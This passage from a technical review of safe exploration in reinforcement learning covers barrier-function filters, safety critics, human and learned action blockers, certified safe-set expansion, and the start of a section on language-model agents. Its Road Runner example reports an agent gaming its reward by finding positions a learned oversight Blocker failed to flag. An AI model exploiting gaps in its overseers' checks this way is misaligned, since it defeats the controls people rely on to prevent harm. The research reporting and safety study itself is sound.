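Engineers who know a machine's equations of motion can get a stronger guarantee. A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside a set of safe states and zero on its boundary. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as forward invariance, which means that a machine starting in the set never leaves it. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u when the controller applies the action u. The condition on u is

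∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the condition lets h fall quickly when the machine is well inside the set, more slowly near the boundary, and not at all on it. For h to be a control barrier function, every state must have at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Of the actions that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action.

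*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a version for machines that act in steps:

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ), with η between 0 and 1

Let h be a robot's distance to a ledge, and suppose a filter allows only actions that satisfy h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(x_t), with η = 0.2. From 50 centimetres away, the robot may come at most 10 centimetres closer on its next step and, if it does, at most 8 on the one after. After ten steps it is still at least 5 centimetres away. Applying the inequality T times gives h(x_T) ≥ (1 − η)^T h(x₀), which is never negative. This bound also holds for random actions if the filter checks each action after the agent adds the noise. The continuous-time theorem in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is more restrictive because it requires a controller whose output changes smoothly enough with the state. Noise that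 jumps from one instant to the next violates that condition.

Finding h can be difficult. If a robot has momentum, h can't be based on distance alone. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, so h has to subtract that stopping distance.

### A safety critic and a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, need no equations of motion. They train a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

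Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if state s is itself a violation and 0 otherwise. A task policy trained only to maximize reward proposes actions. If a proposed action's Q_risk exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to lower Q_risk, chooses the action instead.

The discount factor γ_risk determines how early this happens. If γ_risk is 0.8, a certain collision 20 steps away has a risk value of about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the recovery policy would take over about ten steps before impact.

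The critic needs examples of violations before the agent starts learning. In the navigation tasks, these examples came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle from various starting points. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but performance dropped with fewer.

Recovery RL was tested against five earlier safe methods in six simulated environments, with ten runs each. Its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times that of the next best method, over three runs. These ratios don't show how safe the robot was, since doubling the successes raises the ratio as much as halving the violations.

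The recovery policy does not formally guarantee safety. In most of the tasks, it was already active when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a person instead when the critic detects danger.

### Learning the way back

Another kind of critic estimates whether the agent can undo an action before taking it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. The reset policy has a value estimate, Q_reset(s, a). If the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. With a reset reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q_reset estimates the probability of returning to the starting state.

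This method needs no model or prior data, only a reward for returning. However, the agent has to encounter a danger, or something like it, before it can learn to avoid it. Value estimates are also unreliable in new states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of 20 networks. In most experiments, they stop the forward policy if any network gives a value below the threshold. An agent with a single network failed to learn one of the tasks and still needed many manual resets.

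In simulation, their method used half as many manual resets as ordinary training on a puck-pushing task, and about a tenth as many for a two-legged runner on a cliff. These figures don't measure the number of accidents. Ordinary training had a manual reset after every episode, even if nothing had gone wrong. Their agent asked for one only after its reset policy had failed a set number of times, so a runner that fell off the cliff could stay at the bottom for several episodes and add only one reset to the total.

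### A person who blocks actions

A person can watch the agent and block dangerous actions when nobody can specify the danger in advance. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, slowed down so that the overseer could react. For about four and a half hours, the overseer replaced every action that would have caused a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle into a forbidden zone in Pong. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the overseer permanently.

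In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes with oversight, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without it. Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the agent replay an easy level and score more points. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote, a position that the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. Twenty minutes spent correcting labels cut the death rate twentyfold, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

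The human time required is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a human had to watch for about 4.4 hours to collect the training set (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). The time was this short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations, so collecting the same training set would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where agents take a very long time to reach the rooms with dangerous ledges.

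Their Pong experiment also separates the effect of exploration noise from that of learning. After mastering the game, the agent still attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. Making its policy deterministic while learning continued raised this rate to 0.079. Keeping the randomness but stopping the learning lowered it to 0.003, and removing both lowered it to zero. Most attempts therefore came from policy updates that made the agent forget what it had learned, so the Blocker would still have been needed without the noise.

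According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train real robots with human takeovers still generally rely on the operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's method gives these jobs to an intervention agent that learns alongside the policy, and keeps the person as a backup.

### When noise meets a filter

A filter can stop a noisy action only if it is applied after the agent adds the noise. Even then, it changes what the agent learns. Suppose the mean action is 0.9, σ is 0.1, and the filter clips every action above 1 to 1. The limit is one standard deviation above the mean, so 16% of the executed actions are exactly 1. If the agent samples 1.2 and the robot executes 1, the learning algorithm has to credit the resulting return to either 1.2 or 1.

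Computing an ordinary policy gradient from the clipped action, rather than the one sampled, biases the update. The score (a − μ)/σ² should average zero, but clipping lowers the average executed action to 0.892, which makes the average score −0.83. If every action earned the same return, there would be nothing to learn, yet the updates would push the mean away from the limit if that return was 1 and towards it if it was −1. A baseline reduces this error but doesn't remove it in general.

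Crediting the sampled action avoids the problem because the filter becomes part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 proof that this gradient estimate is unbiased. However, *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) points out that the estimate is noisier than necessary. For example, samples of 1.05 and 1.3 have very different scores even though the robot does the same thing both times. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) removes this source of noise by using the fact that all such samples lead to the same action, and proves that its estimate is unbiased and has lower variance.

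Neither estimate stops the mean from drifting past the limit. With a mean of 1.5 and σ still at 0.1, the robot executes exactly 1 on all but about one action in 3.5 million, so it has practically stopped exploring. An entropy bonus would still reward the policy's randomness, even though that randomness almost never changes what the robot does. Small changes to the mean have almost no effect on the return, so training does little to bring the mean back within the limit. If someone removes the filter, the robot will act at 1.5. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which growing variance puts more samples out of range and these samples increase the gradient. The paper also calls the gradient biased, which conflicts with the 2020 proof, but the drift is a problem whether or not the gradient is biased.

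### Penalties, projection and bounded distributions

A filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call "action aliasing". A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, usually w times the squared size of the correction. At a mean of 1.5 with w = 1, the penalty falls at a rate of about 1 point per unit as the mean moves back towards the limit, so the agent learns to return. The penalty also changes the objective, and a large w can make the agent avoid useful actions near the boundary.

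Differentiable projection makes the correction part of the policy network, so the gradient passes through it. But when a proposed action is already beyond the limit, moving it further out doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Researchers usually add a separate loss to bring the proposed action back within the limit. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties.

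They compared these options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, all in simulation, with seven training runs each. They prove that A2C, which trains a stochastic policy, makes the same updates whether the filter is in the environment without penalties or in the policy without an added loss or critic. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, several runs with basic projection failed to converge, and basic projection did worse than leaving the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum. At least one version of projection with an added loss or critic matched or beat penalties on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalties slightly hurt A2C on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles.

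A policy can also draw its actions from a distribution that ends at the limit, so none need correcting. A truncated Gaussian does this by cutting off the tail beyond the limit and scaling up the rest. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) gives exact formulas for sampling from it and for its entropy when the safe set is an interval in each dimension. For other shapes, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes alternatives such as pulling every action towards the centre of the safe set.

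A beta distribution only produces values between 0 and 1, and two positive parameters, α and β, determine its shape. The table compares these policies when the limit is 1, using a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and σ = 0.1 before clipping or truncation.

| Policy | Average action | Exactly at 1 | Above 0.99, including 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 0.892 | 16% | 18% |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.871 | 0% | 3% |
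| Beta, α = 9, β = 1 | 0.900 | 0% | 9% |

If the filter is slightly wrong and the true edge is at 0.99, clipping sends 18% of actions over it, six times as many as truncation (last column).

The beta policy in the table has a standard deviation of 0.09. Raising this to 0.1 with the same mean would require β = 0.8, which would make the density infinite at the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that gradients become delicate in such cases. *Exciting Action* (2024) notes that a beta distribution must satisfy σ² < μ(1 − μ), so its noise has to shrink as the mean approaches the limit. At a mean of 0.99, σ must stay below 0.0995. A lower bound of σ_min = 0.1 therefore prevents the policy from having a mean this close to the limit.

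Bounded distributions solve the problem of credit, but the bounds themselves still have to come from a model, a critic or a person.

### Filters on real robots

An agent trained without a safety filter may behave badly when one is added later. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied this in simulation and on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. Including the filter during training let the controller learn to account for it and improved performance. Markgraf and colleagues report that the drone experiments also confirmed that penalties proportional to the filter's correction work better than constant penalties or none.

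*CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) goes further and tries to make the filter unnecessary after training. The method filters actions during training with a control barrier function and adds a barrier term to the reward. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in real-world settings with no filter running. This is good evidence that a policy can stop depending on its filter. However, removing the filter also removes its guarantee, and showing that the policy alone is safe from rare failures would take a very large number of runs. Alshiekh and colleagues keep their shield on after training because penalising unsafe choices doesn't ensure that the final policy never makes them.

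### When the filter is wrong

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the agent's eventual performance if it permits enough actions. But real filters rely on imperfect models. In the earlier example, the safety layer cut a move of 0.5 to 0.3 so that the robot would stop exactly at the edge. If wet gravel makes the true sensitivity 1.5 instead of 1, the robot ends up at 1.15, past the edge. The same happens with any larger move, because the layer cuts that to 0.3 too.

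The usual solution is to add a margin for the worst error. Suppose the robot can land up to e centimetres closer to the ledge than its model predicts. The filter then requires the predicted distance to be at least (1 − η)h + e, so the true distance is still at least (1 − η)h and the guarantee holds. With η = 0.2 and e = 2 centimetres, the robot can't get closer than e/η, or 10 centimetres. On gravel, where e might be 5 centimetres, the minimum distance rises to 25 centimetres, and no action satisfies the condition on both sides of a path less than 50 centimetres wide. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) strengthens the barrier condition in a similar way for machines that don't know their own state exactly.

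Margins can take up a lot of space. In the three-dimensional ball task, Dalal and colleagues started corrections 0.1 units from each wall of a box 1 unit wide, which excluded 49% of the box's volume. A margin also guarantees safety only if the error has a known maximum. Errors from gusts of wind may have no maximum, in which case a margin can only make an accident unlikely, as with the upper bound on σ.

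Nobody knows e for a learned critic. Tests on random examples can't reliably determine it, because the agent may find and exploit the critic's errors, as it did in Road Runner. Even without such exploitation, the Blocker would have to be very accurate. At 0.012 attempted catastrophes per episode, the Pong agent would make about 120 attempts in 10,000 episodes, so the Blocker could miss no more than about 1 in 12,000 to keep the total risk to 1%. If it missed none of 120 test catastrophes, that would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 1 in 40.

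Robust margins therefore answer the objection where physics or engineering limits the error, but they help much less when a filter relies on a neural network's output. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that worst-case margins make a controller conservative, but uncertainty about a model's parameters is epistemic, so the machine can reduce it by collecting data as it runs. On the gravel path, cutting e from 5 centimetres to 2 would reduce the path width the robot needs from 50 centimetres to 20, but the robot would have to collect the data without stepping off the edge.

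## How can an agent learn which untried actions are safe?

Adding random noise to its steps is a poor way for the robot to learn how gravel shifts underfoot. Most of the noisy steps land close to the mean foothold, where the robot already has plenty of data, and some of the others land past the edge.

An agent can use its epistemic uncertainty to decide what to explore. It keeps a set of places or actions that it has good reason to believe are safe, and tries the one it expects to learn the most from. If the result shows that neighbouring ones are safe too, the agent adds them to the set.

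### How a safe set grows

Let g(s) measure the safety of a place s, which counts as safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent doesn't know g. It does have to know at least one safe place before it starts, and a limit L on how much g can change per unit of distance. (In this section L refers to safety or to the dynamics, not to the return.)

From its measurements, the agent computes a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) that contain g(s) with high probability. A place s′ in the safe set then certifies every place s for which

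l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2 and the agent has measured a safety of exactly 0.8 where it stands. At a distance x, safety can't be lower than 0.8 − 2x, so everything within 0.4 units is safe. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.2, the lower bound is 0.6 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.3.

The agent then goes to the place in the safe set where u − l is largest, usually choosing among places near the border, where a measurement can show that more places are safe. It measures g there, updates the bounds and enlarges the set. If safety actually falls by 1 per unit in some direction, the safe region ends 0.8 units away. With exact measurements, the agent certifies places up to 0.4 units away, then 0.6, then 0.7, halving the remaining distance each time without passing the edge.

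Setting L too high slows exploration. With L = 10, each measurement covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, so the agent needs 42 measurements instead of 7 to get within 0.01 of the edge. Setting L too low is worse, because the agent can certify unsafe places as safe. If safety falls by 4 per unit and the agent assumes 2, it certifies a place 0.4 units away whose true safety is −0.8.

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, runs this loop with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats g as a random smooth function. The model gives a mean and a standard deviation for every point, and the standard deviation is small near measurements and large far from them. The bounds are the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the points that might enlarge the safe set or be the best. It suits problems such as tuning a controller,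 where each point is a combination of settings. Wendl and colleagues note that methods of this kind have succeeded on real machines, but only with a few parameters.

### Why the agent must be able to return

SafeOpt can test any certified point directly, whatever it tested before. A walking robot, however, has to reach each place it tests and then leave. The level floor of a hollow may be safe to stand on, but if the sides are steep and loose, a robot that climbs down may never get out to explore anywhere else.

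Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) replaced the assumption that every environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, with a condition on how the agent explores. The agent may follow an exploration policy only if, under its present beliefs about the environment, it has at least a chosen probability of being able to return to its starting state. If a robot gives a 95% chance that the sides of a hollow are firm enough to climb, and the required probability is 99%, it has to stay out until it has tested similar slopes elsewhere. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that searching all the policies that satisfy this condition is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm therefore searches a smaller group of policies that all satisfy the condition, and may miss some safe exploration.

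SafeMDP, published by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause in 2016, combines this idea with SafeOpt's confidence bounds. The agent adds a new state to the safe set only if the bounds certify it as safe, the agent can reach it from the current set, and the agent can return through certified states.

Learning which untried actions are safe is slow with Gaussian processes, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of each state. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for every state on a grid, so adding a measurement takes the same time no matter how many came before.

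More data can't remove all the error in the bound, because measurements taken up to λ away can differ from the local value by Lλ. In the paper's main experiment, L was 0.08, λ was 1, the measurement noise was 0.04 and the grid had 400 squares. For a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a margin of ±0.33 after one nearby measurement, ±0.14 after ten and ±0.10 after a hundred, but never less than ±0.08.

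CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that the agent knows L, starts on safe squares and knows exactly where each action leads. Only the safety and reward of the squares are unknown. It guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the agent never enters an unsafe square, which is far stronger than a limit on expected cost. The guarantee on reward is weaker. The final policy's return comes within 2β/(1 − γ) of that of the best policy restricted to the safe squares, where β is the target margin and must exceed Lλ. With γ = 0.99 and the settings above, this bound is more than 16 points, out of a maximum return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

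The policy is deterministic, with no noise added to its actions. During exploration, the agent picks the square with the widest confidence interval among those bordering uncertified squares that may be safe. It walks there over certified squares only. Once all the intervals are narrow enough, it starts pursuing reward.

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses Gaussian processes. On the 400-square grid, neither entered an unsafe square and both found similar rewards, although CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations. They also tested both methods on a 40 × 40 grid built from satellite data on Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees made a sixth of the squares unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore this grid and entered no unsafe squares, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered one.

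The gain in speed is convincing, but the claim that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe squares is not. The reported count of 1,979 exceeds the grid's total of 1,600 squares, of which about 1,330 were safe. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison is also designed to stop enlarging its safe set early. A difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer.

### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

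A rover with a known map can plan a route through certified squares. The robot on the gravel can't predict exactly where its foot will land, so it has to learn a model of its own dynamics, and an error in that model can take it outside the safe set.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a machine is stable. The function v(x) is zero at a resting state, such as standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If every step from anywhere in the region v(x) ≤ c lowers v, a machine that starts there stays there and settles towards the resting state. An agent with a learned model certifies the region only if v falls for every next state within the model's confidence bounds.

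For example, let x be how far the robot leans from upright, with v(x) = |x|. Suppose the model predicts that the controller halves the lean at each step, with an error of at most 0.2x², because the robot has little data on large leans. The lean is certain to shrink if

0.5|x| + 0.2x² < |x|

which holds for leans below 2.5 units. If new data halve the possible error, the limit doubles to 5. The agent collects these data inside the certified region, by trying uncertain actions whose worst outcome still leaves it inside.

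Berkenkamp and colleagues trained a neural network to control a simulated pendulum this way without letting it fall. Their method needs an initial safe controller and a dynamics model with known smoothness. Wendl and colleagues note that it also requires resetting the system by hand at every time step and dividing the states into a grid. Stability is also a strict form of safety, since a robot can walk safely without ever coming to rest.

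How far can such an expansion go? The agent needs a better model to enlarge its safe region, and a larger region to get the data for a better model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define the end point as an equilibrium, where neither can improve the other. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), represents the agent's knowledge as a list of possible next states for every state and action. It repeats two steps:

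1. Find the largest "feasible zone", the set of state-action pairs from which the agent can obey the constraints forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occur.
2. Try every pair in the zone, record what happens, and delete outcomes elsewhere that the new data rule out.

The second step again depends on a limit L, this time on how fast outcomes change with the state and action. If L is 1.73 and an action has just taken the agent from state A to state B, the same action taken one unit away from A must lead to a state within 1.73 units of B. The agent can delete any listed outcome farther from B than that.

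Yang and colleagues prove that the list never grows and the zone never shrinks. They also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. Their safety guarantee allows no chance of failure, but it assumes a deterministic world, a value of L that isn't too low, and an initial list that always includes the true outcome. The agent must also be able to start a run from any state it chooses, though it can't stop a run to avoid an accident. It tries every pair in the zone systematically instead of using action noise.

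In simulation, SEE never violated a constraint. It found 96% of the largest possible zone for a unicycle steering round an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. For a "double integrator", an object that the agent pushes along a line, it found all of the zone in eight rounds. This last result was sensitive to L, whose true value was 1.73:

| Assumed L | Rounds before stopping | Share of the largest zone found |
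|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

Overestimating L by 10% added two rounds of exploration, while overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately. Engineers working with real machines rarely know such a constant to within 16%, and underestimating it removes the guarantee. On the double integrator, SEE also needed a small region where the agent knew the dynamics exactly from the start. When this region was reduced to a single state and action, SEE found only 0.04% of the zone.

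Finding every outcome that the data rule out is NP-hard too, so the practical version uses a quicker test that leaves some of them on the list. These extra outcomes make the agent more cautious, which may be one reason the pendulum's zone stayed small. Even the quicker test's computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The pendulum had about 3,000 pairs, while a grid with ten values for each of a walking robot's 12 joint angles would have a trillion states before counting speeds or actions.

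### Certifying policies instead of places

Two other methods from 2026 avoid such grids by checking the safety of whole policies rather than individual states. Both keep the expected cost of every training episode within a budget d, but an average within budget can still permit rare catastrophes.

SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, starts with a safe but mediocre policy, the prior, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. A new policy proposes actions. Before the agent takes each one, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior to the end, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the prior for the rest of the episode.

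Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 1, the agent has used 0.4, and the predicted cost of the action and everything after it is 0.3. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.4, the total is 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the prior takes over. Once more data have cut the penalty to 0.1, the total is 0.8 and the agent can take the action. The prior resembles a recovery policy, except that it also performs the task, while a recovery policy only has to avoid danger.

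The new policy learns in simulated episodes generated by the model, where it can do no damage. In these episodes it receives a bonus for uncertainty, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts poorly. On the real machine, the same uncertainty counts as a penalty and limits how far the agent goes. A simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid the takeover only where it can do better than the prior. In tests without this early ending, the agent still incurred high safety penalties on two tasks.

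The proof assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics, known smoothness constants, confidence bounds that contain the true dynamics, and a prior that meets the budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible. Under these assumptions, with a chosen probability, every episode's policy meets the budget. If the dynamics are also simple enough to learn, the total reward lost by not acting optimally from the start grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

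The safety test works with or without random actions, but the proof about lost reward depends on them. It relates what the agent learns while following the prior to what it would have learned from the best policy's actions, so the prior must have some chance of taking those actions. The proof therefore requires the prior to be a truncated Gaussian with a variance above zero. The guarantee about lost reward becomes weaker as the prior's noise decreases.

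In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on, SOOPER's average cost stayed within its limit throughout training, and it performed at least as well as any other method that met the limit. Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled car, which takes 60 commands a second, to drive round three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within its cost limit. These versions measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of neural networks disagreed. The theorem covers them only if that measure is accurate, which the experiments support but can't establish for situations the car never met.

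Another way to handle an uncertain model is to test each policy in many possible models of the environment. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw M random models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and require a policy to stay within the budget, minus a safety margin, in all of them. As data arrive, they clip each model to the current confidence bounds. If at least one of the M models is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy is safe in the real environment too.

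The SBSRL method requires exploration instead of giving it a bonus. The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are safe in all M models and whose expected path contains at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this uncertainty requirement, the requirement doesn't change the agent's choice. If no safe policy meets it, the agent has little left to learn from safe policies, and exploration ends.

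The theory assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics, a known limit B on how far the true dynamics depart from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every initially plausible model. Under these assumptions, with a chosen probability, every episode's policy stays within the budget and exploration ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is nearly as good as the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a robot that walks safely with 30-centimetre and 60-centimetre strides, but stumbles off the path with a 45-centimetre stride, may never discover the longest one. The theory uses deterministic policies, so SBSRL needs no action noise.

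The number of models that the theorem requires is enormous. To have a 95% chance that one is close enough, M must be at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)))

where D is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required closeness tightens. With D = 4 and B = 3, this is nearly 200 million even if φ is zero. The experiments used 30 models with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues say openly that the neural version is a heuristic that doesn't inherit the theorems. Their main Gaussian-process experiments also sampled each step of a simulated run separately, which the proof doesn't cover.

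SBSRL nevertheless stayed within budget in every episode and came close to the best possible return when tested on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, with five runs each. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty prevented violations. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explores during its first few episodes.

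A similar race car started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The test measured the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. The car improved its reward and stayed within this limit, while the version that used only average estimates lost more energy in collisions. Safety here meant avoiding hard crashes, and three runs provide little evidence about rare ones.

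### Is safety possible without prior knowledge?

Each of these methods starts from a safe patch of ground, small zone or policy, and assumes a connection between what the agent has tried and what it hasn't. Yang and colleagues prove that a feasible zone can't grow beyond its current maximum unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside, which requires some form of continuity. Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because no policy can then count as safe.

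An agent cannot tell whether an untried action is safe if nothing it knows applies to that action. Suppose it has never pressed a red button, and its knowledge of other buttons doesn't apply to this one. The button might open a store of rewards or destroy the agent, and everything the agent has seen so far would be the same in either case. If it never presses the button, it misses any rewards, but pressing it risks destruction.

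Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a theorem about this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They showed that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between what it can expect to earn and the most it could earn from its present situation shrinks to zero over time. The theorem assumes that the agent can never get arbitrarily close to the highest conceivable reward in the true environment.

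Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent receives 0.9 per step by leaving the button alone. The class of environments includes one that matches everything seen so far, except that pressing the button gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that is sure to become optimal in that environment has to try the button. One harmless press wouldn't be enough, because in another environment pressing gives that reward only after the thousandth step. The agent must therefore keep trying until the button destroys it or it loses the ability to press. If it were already receiving 1 per step, no button could offer more, so the theorem has to exclude that case.

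Asymptotic optimality doesn't protect the agent, because it compares policies only from the agent's current situation onwards. Once the agent is destroyed, all policies are equally bad, so every policy counts as optimal.

The theorem rules out a general method that needs no assumptions, always finds the best behaviour and stays safe. It gives no timescale, so it doesn't predict that any particular robot will wreck itself. An agent might run for its whole working life without trying the fatal action. The theorem doesn't apply to the four methods from 2026, because they assume limits on what an untried action can do and seek the best policy only among those they can show to be safe.

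### Asking for help

An agent can also ask someone who knows the dangers instead of trying to find the best policy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The probability of a handover depends on how much Mentee expects to learn from it. They prove that Mentee's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, a more modest goal than optimality that doesn't require trying everything.

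The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It would therefore avoid an untried action that one of its models predicts is fatal. On its own it would learn very little, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before, even one its designers never thought to forbid. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. However, the agent is an idealised reasoner and can't be implemented as a practical algorithm.

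*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must ask for help. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent aims to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which even small risks can greatly reduce if they recur.

They first show that, in general, an agent either asks for help in a constant fraction of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the race car asked about just 1% of its 60 commands a second, its mentor would face 36 questions a minute for as long as the car kept driving.

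Learning safely is easier if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule simple enough that standard methods could learn it if mistakes were harmless, and if the mentor's answer in one situation also helps in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the number of rounds grows, the fraction in which the algorithm asks for help approaches zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

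The second condition serves much the same purpose as the limit L. A robot that has asked about one patch of gravel can use the answer for the next only if it has reason to think that the two behave alike. A mentor can therefore replace the known safe starting point, but the agent still needs an assumption about which situations are similar. The mentor must also answer correctly before the robot has to act. These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so a robot whose mentor misjudges the gravel can meet them and still fall.

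## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language model is a stochastic policy because it draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. The state s is the prompt and everything written since, and the action a is the next token. The distribution is again a softmax with temperature τ, but it uses logits, which are numbers the network computes for each token in its vocabulary, instead of estimated returns.

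A language-model agent also has tools. Some of its tokens form a command, a program runs it on a computer, and the output becomes part of the next state. The agent's exploration noise comes from how it chooses tokens, and this noise affects the computer only through the commands those tokens form.

Developers typically train such an agent by having it attempt the same task several times and using a policy gradient to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward, for example by checking a math answer or running tests on code. Training works only if the attempts differ. With eight attempts and a 50% success rate, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. At a 95% success rate, this happens 66% of the time, and if the baseline is the average reward of the eight, the agent learns nothing from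 the task in those cases.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers measure how much a model is still exploring by its entropy. At a single token it is

H(s) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens and 11.5 for an even choice among 100,000. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the policy entropy as the average of H over the tokens of sampled responses.

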